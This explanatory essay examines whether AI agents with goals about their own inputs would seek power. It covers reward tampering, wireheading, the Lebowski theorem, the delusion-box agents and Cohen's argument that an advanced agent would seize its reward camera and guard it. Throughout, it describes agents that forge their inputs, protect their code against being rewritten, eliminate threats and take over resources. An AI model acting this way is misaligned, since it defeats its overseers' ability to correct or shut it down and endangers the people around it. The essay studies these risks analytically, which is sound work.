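# Goals about the world and goals about one's own inputs: what an ungrounded AI agent would pursue, and whether it would seek power

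## Two kinds of goal and the argument that links them to safety

Suppose an artificial agent has the task of keeping a greenhouse at 22 degrees. It can run the heater until the air is warm, or it can press a hot brick against the thermometer. Either way, the thermometer will read 22. If the agent's goal is warm air, only the heater will achieve it. This goal is distal, because its fulfilment depends on a state of the world beyond the agent's sensors. If the goal is a reading of 22, the brick will achieve it too. This goal is proximal, because its fulfilment depends only on the sensor readings or reward signals the agent receives.

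The difference matters to a dispute about the dangers of AI. Much of the worry about advanced systems is that they would gather resources and resist control to make the world fit their goals. One possible reply is that a system whose internal symbols refer to nothing outside it could have only proximal goals, and so would manipulate its own inputs and leave everyone else alone.

### What an agent has to work with

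Definitions of an agent differ in strictness. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, require only that an agent sense and act in a continuous loop, so that its outputs affect its later inputs. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a stricter definition, in which an agent pursues objectives guided by a model of the world. An ordinary thermostat meets the first definition but arguably not the second. The stricter definition matters here because an agent with no model of the greenhouse could come to use the brick only by accident.

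The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets signals from. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at a given moment, here a temperature reading. Reward is a number that scores how well things are going. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that led to more reward becomes more likely.

The agent never sees the state of its environment directly. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, writes this hidden state as *z* and the agent's belief about it as *q*. This belief is a probability distribution over possible states, based on the history the agent has seen. A distal goal ranks outcomes by *z*, and a proximal goal ranks them by the observations or rewards the agent receives.

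Designers can choose either kind of goal. As de Blanc (2011) noted in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a goal can concern anything from an agent's own inputs to distant physical objects. His example of a distal goal, keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, is close to the greenhouse. But an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms may later adopt quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects, and then it is unclear what would satisfy the old goal. A goal about inputs avoids this problem, since the possible sequences of inputs stay the same whichever theory the agent holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a goal of this kind, which is to maximise the values on its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory, arguing that builders care about changes in the environment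 and that a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

### From the air to the weights

"Its own inputs" covers several links between the air in the greenhouse and the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. An agent could interfere at any of these links.

| Link | In the greenhouse | Control at that link |
|---|---|---|
| World state | The temperature of the air | Run the heater |
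| Sensor | The thermometer | Press a hot brick against it |
| Observation | The reading on its way to the computer | Feed a constant 22 into the wire |
| Reward function | The program that scores each reading | Rewrite it to give every reading full marks |
| Reward value | The score in memory | Overwrite the score |
| Weight update | The change that training makes to the agent | Block the change or steer it |

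Only the top row describes the task. An agent that cares about the readings would need only the wire, while one that cares about the reward value would target the memory cell and could ignore the thermometer.

The chain can also split, with the observation and the reward following separate routes. *Environmental goals*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives an example in which the designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. A fake picture in the agent's camera would bring no reward unless it also fooled the person. A language model in training often never receives the reward value as an input; the training algorithm uses it to change the model's weights.

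Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated several of these links with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can close its eyes instead of cleaning. They also pointed out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of action could tamper with that hardware. If a human is part of the process that computes the reward, they added, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This incentive counts against the idea that an agent's interest in its own reward is harmless.

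The reward channel is the whole physical and computational path by which a reward value is produced and reaches the agent or its training process. Reward tampering means changing how the reward is produced or delivered instead of doing the task. Input tampering is reward tampering that falsifies what the reward function receives but leaves the function intact, as the brick does. "Wireheading" is an older and looser word for an agent's direct control of its own reward. Reward hacking is the broadest term and covers every unintended route to a high score. An agent that keeps the air at 22 degrees by sealing the vents until the plants rot has hacked its reward without touching the channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that tampering needs a different remedy from this kind of hacking. A better measure of what the grower wants would deal with the rotting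 plants but do little against the brick. To prevent input tampering, the designers would have to put the measuring equipment out of the agent's reach.

### The argument in four steps

Two more terms are necessary. Grounding is whatever connection makes a system's internal states refer to particular things outside it. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, control or protection from interference because they help with many different goals. Carlsmith's hypothesis is that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reason to seek power, whatever their objectives, since power helps in pursuing them. The argument at issue tries to exempt one class of agents from that hypothesis:

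1. The system lacks grounded reference to external objects.
2. So its goals can concern only its inputs or its reward.
3. An agent can control its inputs and its reward locally, by acting on a sensor, a wire or a memory cell.
4. So it has little reason to seek power in the world.

No single author appears to have put forward all four steps together. The argument is a reconstruction from the work of people who were mostly arguing about something else.

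Step 1 belongs to the philosophy of language. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject an argument for it that they call "very tempting", which is that a language model's words cannot refer because it takes in only strings of symbols and has no direct dealings with the world. Drawing on the externalist view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history, they suggest, without claiming to prove it, that a model might inherit reference along with the words. Ostertag (2025) replies that a term's history does not in general fix what it refers to, so their quick argument fails. His reply removes one defence of reference but does not show that reference is absent. The dispute concerns systems that handle only text, and step 1 applies much less obviously to a greenhouse controller with a thermometer and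 a heater.

Step 2 most closely resembles a problem that Yudkowsky (2016) described in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. If designers want an AI to cure cancer and show it healthy patients through a webcam, it receives a pattern of pixels, and the problem is how it gets from those pixels to a goal about the patients. In *AGI Ruin*, his later list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to make training point a system at particular things in its environment rather than at shallow functions of its sense data and reward. His claim is about what designers can reliably bring about, so it is weaker than step 2, which is about what goals a system can have at all. He also draws the opposite conclusion about safety, because he counts this difficulty among the reasons advanced AI would probably kill everyone.

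Ma and Narayanan would reject a different step in the argument. They argue that motivation itself needs grounding, because a system that only manipulates symbols can learn which ones go together but has no basis for ranking one state as better than another. An ungrounded system would then have no goals, not even proximal ones. They also make the requirements for grounding weak enough that a purely digital agent could meet them. Their example is a language model with tools and memory that tries to make money on the internet and gets its grounding from those tools and from conversation with a cooperative person.

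A popular version of steps 3 and 4 is known as the Lebowski theorem. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed it in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, which said that a superintelligent AI would not bother with any task harder than hacking its reward function. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning using a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of smiles. The machine could turn the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but it would be faster and less risky to corrupt the cameras that count the smiles, or to raise the counter directly. The argument holds that every catastrophic plan has an easier alternative of this kind. The post presents the argument charitably without endorsing it and reports that most safety researchers reject it. Bach's claim is meant to cover every superintelligent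 system with a reward function to hack, whether or not the system is grounded, so anyone who accepts it does not need steps 1 and 2.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches something like step 4 without discussing inputs. He traces the desire for dominance to natural selection, which shaped organisms that must compete for resources to stay alive. Language models have no such history and nothing to keep alive, he argues, so they have no goals of their own and take any goals they have from their users. He thinks they lack a drive, and that grounding would not provide one. A robot body could in principle solve the grounding problem, he says, but the robot would still lack inherent values. But a goal taken from someone else can also do harm. *Math for AI safety* recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. They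 got the goal from another AI agent, and no human was its source. That goal also seems to have been about something in the world.

### Computed from inputs, or about inputs

Step 2 is appealing partly because it conflates what the greenhouse agent bases its choices on with what its goal is about. The agent has only its readings and the record of its own actions, so it must use those to compute whatever it bases its choices on. This does not imply that its goal is about its readings.

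A small calculation shows the gap. Say the agent begins 10 percent confident that the air is warm. The thermometer shows 22 in 95 percent of cases when the air is warm and in 5 percent when it is cold. An honest reading of 22 then raises the agent's confidence to about 68 percent. Now suppose the agent has just pressed the brick against the bulb. The thermometer will show 22 whatever the air is like, so the reading carries no information and the confidence stays at 10 percent. An agent with the proximal goal scores the two readings alike. An agent with the distal goal scores each outcome by its belief about the air, and for that agent the brick is a waste of effort. Both work from the same data. (The distal agent does need to know what hot bricks do to thermometers, and to remember having used one.)

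This holds generally. Amodei and colleagues cite a known result that, even when an agent sees only part of the world, there is always a reward function over its actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, obtained by replacing the hidden state with the agent's belief about it. This function is often too complicated to use in practice. But a goal about the air can still be written entirely in terms of readings and actions, so a reward function written that way does not show that the agent cares about readings.

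The reward numbers don't settle the matter either. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they express, so two sets of numbers that express the same preferences mean the same thing. Abel and Ho also observe that when an agent receives only a stream of observations, its wants must show up in how it steers that stream. This doesn't support step 2, because it concerns where wants become visible, and a want for warm air will usually be visible there too, as a run of accurate readings near 22.

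The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent has to choose between them. For example, one button might warm the air but break the thermometer, while another locks the display at 22 but lets in the frost. As long as the thermometer works and the agent cannot tamper with it, both goals produce the same behaviour, so training under those conditions rewards them equally. The designer's intentions do not change this, because a variable named "air temperature" still holds whatever the thermometer sends.

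### What such an agent would do

There are four main views of what an agent would do once it could reach its own reward channel. The first and least worrying is that it would settle for controlling its inputs, for instance with a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents a more alarming view, in which a capable agent would recognise a memory location as the common cause of its past successes, seize it, and guard it against anyone able to switch the machine off. The third view is that designers can make an agent aim at the world itself. Tomasik, for example, describes an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs about the world instead of on raw sensation. The fourth is that reward may shape an agent without becoming its aim. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes this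 possibility, describing systems that end up with goals that merely correlated with reward during training.

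## The view that agents would settle for controlling their inputs

The Lebowski theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Bach's tweet gave only the conclusion, but he explained his reasoning in his talk *The Ghost in the Machine* at a hacker conference in December 2018. His example was a monk who spends 20 years in a monastery learning to produce pleasure in his own mind, and then has no reason to take on the work of raising children. Bach argued that evolution keeps such people rare because those who hack their own rewards leave no descendants. The people who remain can be very clever and still be stupid about what they want. An artificial system has not gone through this selection, and although its builders might protect its reward function with cryptography, Bach was unsure whether that would stop an AI able to "hold a soldering iron to its own brain".

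In the talk, he presented this as a problem for anyone who wants a very intelligent machine to work for them, since the machine might opt out. He did not say that people would be safe from it. The tweet is more relevant to safety. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* says Bach was countering a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that wants paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. According to that page, Bach's AI would foresee how difficult this was and alter itself until it no longer cared about paperclips. The page also quotes a forerunner, Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine first considers whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it.

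### The case for an easy way out

*The Lebowski Theorem* lists shortcuts besides corrupting the cameras that count smiles. An AI able to kill everyone while making paperclips could also bribe a person to change its source code, copy itself with an easier reward function, or beam gamma rays into the memory that holds its score.

Critics usually object that an intelligent agent would know that such tricks do not count. A machine built to win at chess would understand that editing its counter of wins is not winning. The post offers two replies on behalf of the theorem's defenders. First, the machine may understand the difference and still not care, if its designers rewarded it for the counter. Second, the objection fits badly with the rest of the case for alarm. If designers can give a machine such a firm grasp of chess that it refuses every way of cheating, they should also be able to give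 it a firm grasp of "do nothing catastrophic". If they cannot, the machine will probably cheat at chess too.

This second reply is somewhat persuasive. The post responds that designers will have many chances to get a safeguard wrong, and that any one failure could be catastrophic. This explains why a small risk would matter, but it does not show that a machine with a badly specified goal would cause a catastrophe rather than cheat.

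Another version of the view concerns training. A system becomes superintelligent gradually, and one that finds a way to get full reward early on has no use for more intelligence. Its ability to tamper with its reward would then act as a safeguard. But developers want systems that do useful work, so they would discard a system that had stopped working, or block its shortcut and retrain it. This would have much the same effect as natural selection in Bach's story, and the surviving systems would be those that had not stopped at an early shortcut.

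A commenter on the post extends the theorem to agents that refuse to tamper with their own reward or senses. Such an agent would still take the easiest route to its goal that it did not recognise as cheating. For example, a paperclip maximiser might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop making more.

All these versions depend on one plan being easier than another. Another commenter asks whether they assume a lazy AI, and they seem to. An agent that maximises reward has no reason to prefer an easy plan unless effort or delay reduces its reward. It also has no reason to stop after the easy plan has worked if further action would make the reward last longer. We can't determine what an agent would do without specifying what it maximises and over what period.

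### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, specified both for four idealised agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent keeps a history, *h*, of every observation it has received and every action it has taken. It treats its environment as an unknown computer program and starts with a prior probability for each candidate program. As the history grows, it rules out the programs that do not fit. The symbol ρ(*h*) stands for the total prior probability of the programs that still fit.

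A utility function, *u*(*h*), scores each history, and a horizon function sets how much the score at each future step counts. Before it acts, the agent considers every observation that might follow each possible action, then the best action it could take after that, and so on. It picks the action with the highest expected total. No real computer could carry out this calculation in full. Ring and Orseau use this kind of agent because only it is certain to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of practical agents. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

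Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts, an inner environment, such as the greenhouse, and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation, which passes through the box before it reaches the agent. The box is a function from observations to observations, and the agent writes that function. Each of the agent's actions combines a program for the box to run with an ordinary action in the inner environment. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, so a reading of 15 arrives as 15. The greenhouse controller could instead tell the box to turn every reading into 22, whatever it did with the heater. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the box's program, to reflect how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

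The four agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it counts the future | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its latest observation | Equally, up to a fixed number of steps ahead | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set condition, which can happen only once | Each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
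| Prediction-seeking | A correct prediction of its next observation | Equally, up to a fixed number of steps ahead | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Only at one moment, a fixed number of steps ahead | Not consistently |

### When the box becomes worth using

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation. If a delusion box exists, the agent can therefore use it to set its reward to 1 at every step. But the agent may not be certain that a box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it left the box alone.

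Using the box is worth more than P(DB) × 1 per step, even on the pessimistic assumption that a failed attempt earns nothing. Leaving it alone is worth less than P(DB) × *r* + (1 − P(DB)) × 1. This bound is generous to honest work, since it supposes that the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. It simplifies to 1 − P(DB)(1 − *r*). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

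P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)(1 − *r*).

Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB)(2 − *r*) > 1, and so

P(DB) > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that gets an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will switch by the time it is about 67 percent sure the box exists, since 1/1.5 is 0.67. One that gets 0.9 has less to gain and may not switch until it is about 91 percent sure, since 1/1.1 is 0.91. Both figures are upper limits. If honest work gave a reward of *r* whether or not the box existed, and a failed attempt still gave nothing, the agent would switch as soon as P(DB) passed *r*, which is 50 percent for the first agent and 90 percent for the second.

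Higher reward for honest work therefore delays the switch but does not prevent it, because any average below 1 gives a threshold below 1. The agent must know about the box, however, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its environment and become as confident as the argument requires. Their result applies to an agent that has already discovered a shortcut. It does not show that every agent will discover one, although they think an intelligent agent in the real world probably would.

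Yudkowsky made a similar argument earlier. An entry on the LessWrong wiki (2013), citing a January 2005 message to the SL4 mailing list, reports his claim that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Its users could then no longer rely on that channel to train it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, connects the result to the experiment behind the word "wireheading". In 1954 Olds and Milner let a rat press a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard argues that, for a reinforcement-learning agent, the delusion box is precisely analogous to that wire.

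The goal-seeking agent comes closer to Bach's reasoning, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose its goal is to observe two readings of 22 in a row, and warming the greenhouse enough to get them would take five steps. Warming the greenhouse is then worth 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. If the box exists, it could deliver the two readings in two steps, which would be worth 2⁻², or 1/4. So the agent will use the box once P(DB) × 1/4 is greater than 1/32, which means once it is more than 12.5 percent sure that the box exists. In general, the threshold is 2 raised to the power of the steps needed with the box minus the steps needed without it, so each extra step needed without the box halves the confidence the agent needs. If warming the greenhouse would take ten steps and using the box one, a confidence of about 0.2 percent is enough.

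This result depends on how Ring and Orseau define the goal. They let a history contain both observations and actions, but the goal-seeker's utility depends on the observations alone. A utility function that also took account of actions could refuse credit for readings that the agent had forged, as in the earlier calculation with the brick. The goal-seeker uses the box because its utility function leaves out half of what it knows. (Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of its environment.)

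### The agent that wants surprises

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its inputs predictable. While it is learning how an environment works, it makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors, where ρ is the prior probability of the program that runs the environment. If that probability is 1/1024, the agent makes about 10 errors. But to use the box, it only has to learn that its environment contains one. If all the programs with a box have a combined prior probability of 1/8, it makes about 3 errors while learning this. Once the agent assigns more than half its probability to environments with a box, it tells the box to send a simple sequence, such as 22 forever, and predicts every reading correctly.

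The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim of making ρ(*h*) as small as possible, which means ruling out as many candidate programs as it can. Readings it writes itself rule out very little, because it already knows what they will be. With the same numbers, the box alone could never bring ρ(*h*) below 1/8, whereas real observations could bring it down towards 1/1024. So the agent keeps observing the greenhouse. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that can foresee what its actions will reveal, and they expect similar behaviour from a version that has to learn. They say only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use.

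They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. That does not make it safe, since an agent with a strong interest in every part of its environment would not necessarily leave people alone. The example also weakens the case that an agent with goals about its own inputs would be indifferent to the world. The knowledge-seeker's utility depends only on its record of observations and actions and the probabilities it started with, and makes no reference to the greenhouse. Yet the agent has to keep investigating the greenhouse, because it cannot surprise itself with readings it produces itself.

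The other three agents also differ in how much they still observe. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to use the box to replace their observations with invented ones, so they no longer see the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to change the reward part of each observation, and the rest can pass through the box unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but they point out that it can still reason and receive information about the world, which makes it unlike the idle hero of the film.

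### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Up to this point the agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and change it. An external computer of unlimited speed runs whatever code it finds there. Each action now has a third component, the agent's proposal for its next program, but the environment determines which program runs. An agent counts as mortal here because a change to its code could leave it unable to pursue its utility.

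For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent but gets a utility of 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. It would usually leave the box alone, because it needs accurate information about threats to its code. It can also become very cautious. They imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

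They then show that the best strategy for a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can be identical to the survival agent's. Their argument covers a simplified case in which the only programs that can run are the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to 0. The original agent sets the output, which serves as the reward, to 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility. Because the two agents have the same utilities and the same horizon, the same actions are best for both.

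Suppose the greenhouse controller counts reward over the next 100 steps and has set its box to deliver the full reward of 1 per step. If nobody interferes, it will collect 100. If there is a 10 percent chance that the grower will replace its program immediately, the expected total falls to 90. An action that cut this chance to 1 percent would raise the total to 99. Helping the plants would add nothing, because the reward is already at the maximum, so the controller can increase its expected total only by protecting itself from interference. The gain from protection depends on how many steps the agent counts, and it would be small for an agent that counted only the present step.

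This result already counts against the idea that an agent satisfied with its inputs would be harmless. Acquiring protection from interference is a form of power-seeking, so the result bears directly on the fourth step of the safety argument. An agent with easy access to reward loses interest in the greenhouse but still has reason to care about anyone who might rewrite its code. The result doesn't show that the agent would attack the grower or try to take over the world, and in a place with no threats it could do nothing.

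The equivalence also depends on the simpleton setting the reward to 0. Suppose the agent could replace itself with an equally simple program that set the box to deliver 1 forever. In a world without threats, that program would collect as much reward as the original, so the agent would have no reason to preserve its intelligence. This is the closest the model comes to Bach's picture. But if people might switch the machine off, the simple program could do nothing about it, so the agent would have a reason to remain intelligent. Ring and Orseau claim that real reinforcement-learning agents with access to a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", which is broader than their special case strictly supports. Their argument is about the optimal agent, and they consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

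The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict, because the box blinds it to the dangers it has to avoid. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal honestly in the inner environment, unless doing so is dangerous, or first to find a "safe state" in which it can use the box undisturbed for long enough. They suggest that it could reach such a state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment. Hiding would fit the harmless reading fairly well, but eliminating threats would not, since a grower with access to the controller's code is a threat. Ring and Orseau discuss this agent's likely behaviour without a numbered statement or a proof, and they say that much depends on the particular goal.

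The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem. Ring and Orseau imagine a simpleton that lets the true observations through and would therefore make many wrong predictions in a complex environment. This gives the predictor a reason to keep its original code. To protect that code it has to learn about the world, but learning exposes it to observations that it may fail to predict. Ring and Orseau think it may still find the box appealing, and of the four agents it is probably the most likely to shut itself off and pay little attention to the world.

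The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because it cannot keep choosing informative actions if something replaces its program. Survival is not enough for it, though, as Ring and Orseau illustrate with a related agent that gets utility only when an observation surprises it. That agent must stay intact to be surprised, but staying intact does not guarantee surprises, so it must also keep exploring. All four agents thus have some reason to guard their code, including the one that mostly avoids the box. With the box, the reinforcement-learning agent has no other interest that competes with guarding its code.

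Ring and Orseau also make controlling the reward easier than it would be in practice. Nothing in the inner environment can reach the program in their box, so the agent never has to defend that program. A real wire or memory cell sits in a building that people can enter. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* points out that if an AI hacked its reward directly, people would turn it off within days. The commenter adds that if the AI first built another AI to keep its reward at the maximum, the first AI could enjoy that reward until the sun burned out.

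## The view that a capable agent would seize its reward and guard it

Ring and Orseau defined their reinforcement-learning agent's utility function so that the agent valued reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, instead consider an agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. Its designers send a high reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that something is. The paper argues that the agent can never fully separate the reward message from what the message is supposed to be about. It may conclude that what satisfied the designers was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation could prove it wrong.

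If such an agent plans far ahead and is much more capable than people, then on this view it would probably take control of its reward and devote all the resources it can acquire to keeping that control.

### The box and the camera

Their main example sets aside the usual difficulty of measuring what people care about. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect that number.

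In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn a simple instruction like "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions to carry it out. In practice, some physical device has to convey information about the goal to the agent, and the agent may be able to interfere with that device.

After a while, the agent will notice that its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. Cohen calls the hypothesis that reward follows the box the distal model, and the hypothesis that it follows the camera the proximal model. (He takes the terms from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about why a thought is about a tree and not the light travelling from it to the eye.) The agent's history fits both models equally well, because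 nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

The agent can separate them with a sheet of paper. If the box shows 0.6, the agent can write a 1 on the paper and hold it in front of the camera.

| | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| With the paper | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

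The agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. This was predictable from the wiring, since the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. Whenever the number on the box differs from the number the camera sees, the reward will match what the camera sees, so no experiment of this kind can favour the distal model. The agent could also refute the camera model by changing the signal in the wire behind the camera, but that would only move its attention closer to its own hardware.

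The refutation depends on how the agent uses reward. Both models predict the number the agent will receive, and the agent tries to make that number high. In the example of the brick and the thermometer, an agent that cared about warm air would learn nothing from a reading it had forged. But Cohen's agent has to count the forged reward, because its rewards are its only evidence of what it is trying to achieve.

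The designers could try the paper trick themselves during training and mark the resulting rewards as false. Cohen answers that the mark also has to arrive as a physical signal, perhaps from a button. The proximal model can then predict that reward follows the camera as long as nobody presses the button. He accepts that enough complications like this might make the proximal model too elaborate for the agent ever to consider, and he would like other researchers to find out whether that could work.

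### When the agent would run the test

An illustrative calculation, with figures that do not come from the paper, shows why an agent might bother with the paper even if it strongly favoured the distal model. Suppose it gives the proximal model a credence of only 1 percent. If the proximal model is true, controlling the camera will bring 0.2 more reward per step than improving the world would, and the agent counts the next 10,000 steps. The expected gain from finding out is

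0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 20.

A test that loses the agent 1 unit of reward is therefore worth running, even though the agent is 99 percent sure that it will change nothing. An agent that counted only the next 100 steps would expect a gain of 0.2 and would not run the test. An agent that counted all 10,000 steps but gave the proximal model a credence of one in a million would not run it either, since its expected gain would be 0.002.

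The paper's argument requires some assumptions to make this calculation favor the test, and others to get from the test to a catastrophe. Cohen restates all six, in the paper's order, in a follow-up essay for a prize competition on AI risk.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. | Systems that succeed by habit and never consider where their reward comes from |
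| 2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. | Agents that turn down useful experiments, such as a deliberately pessimistic one |
| 3. It probably does not start with a large bias against the proximal model. | Narrow agents, such as a chess program that has only ever encountered chess |
| 4. According to both models, a test to tell them apart costs little. | Agents with short horizons, and agents that no longer see their reward and so cannot run a test |
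| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it. | Agents in confinement so strict that their designers can prove their actions have no effect outside |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win. | Agents that people can still outwit |

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to learn in the first few attempts what raises the score, then use that knowledge in the rest. He thinks much economically valuable work is like this, because the worker has to learn on the job what counts as success.

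Whether the third assumption holds depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. A chess program can explain its rewards with a model in which the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The proximal model has to describe the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. A rational chess program would ignore the proximal model because it is far more complex and no more accurate. But an agent that works among computers and cameras has to represent them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

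This is almost the reverse of the first two steps of the safety argument, which trace proximal goals to missing grounding. Cohen's agent understands the box, the camera and the people around it extremely well, and acquires a proximal goal because its feedback was ambiguous. The chess program, which has no information about the machine it runs on, would keep trying to win at chess. Cohen's agent has to represent the box and the camera as separate objects before it can think of putting paper between them. Better grounding would therefore not prevent the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, and might make it more likely. They leave open whether a lack of grounding could lead to proximal goals in some other way.

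### Securing a reward that is already at its maximum

Once the paper is in place, the agent gets the highest possible reward at every step. On Bach's view, it could now stop. Cohen and his co-authors think it would carry on, because a maximum reward today does not guarantee one tomorrow. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, their article for general readers in The Conversation, points out that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human could damage the camera. More energy can always reduce those risks a little further.

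Cohen's example in the Hear This Idea interview is an agent that could raise the probability of getting maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ by building a comet defence system. A person wouldn't think an improvement of less than one in a million was worth the energy, but this agent loses no reward by using energy, so it would build the system. Ring and Orseau's survival result had already given a reward-maximiser a reason to protect itself. The newer argument adds that this protection has no natural stopping point. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and if the agent is good enough at achieving its goals, there will be none left for them.

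The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the same behaviour in an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The agent glues a photograph of a smile over the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it. The article compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the habit doesn't impair the agent's planning.

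*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the agent's computer would need electricity and replacement parts indefinitely, so securing it could mean controlling much of the economy. The reward available after a takeover would also be so much greater than any before it that the agent might stop caring about ordinary reward and earn it only to avoid suspicion.

The interviewers put something like the Lebowski theorem to Cohen, asking why an agent able to build a comet defence would not edit its own code instead. He gives much the same answer as the commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem*, that people might shut the agent down the next day. The agent would also have to secure the computer, so the plan with the highest expected reward still includes taking over. This answer does not apply to an agent that does not care what happens the next day.

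Cohen also doubts that people could protect themselves by using other AIs to guard the first one. If the guards learn their goals from feedback, they would also want to control that feedback. The stronger agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally powerful agents could make a similar arrangement, since one comet defence would protect both. This argument would not apply to guards built in a way that violates one of the six assumptions.

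A distal goal would not necessarily keep an agent from seeking power either. Cohen concedes that an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power to keep the number on the box high. In his example this would be harmless, because the box by definition measures how good the world is. If the reward instead came from a person reporting their satisfaction, a distal agent would have a reason to hold back, since the person might be unhappy about a takeover. A proximal agent would not have this reason, because its goal is the report itself.

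### How much the argument covers

In his essay, Cohen defines a "sufficiently advanced" agent as one that could take over the world if it wanted to. He does not expect a human-level system to be dangerous in this way, except by helping to create more advanced ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an agent might resist human override, accordingly cites the work as an analysis of a limiting case.

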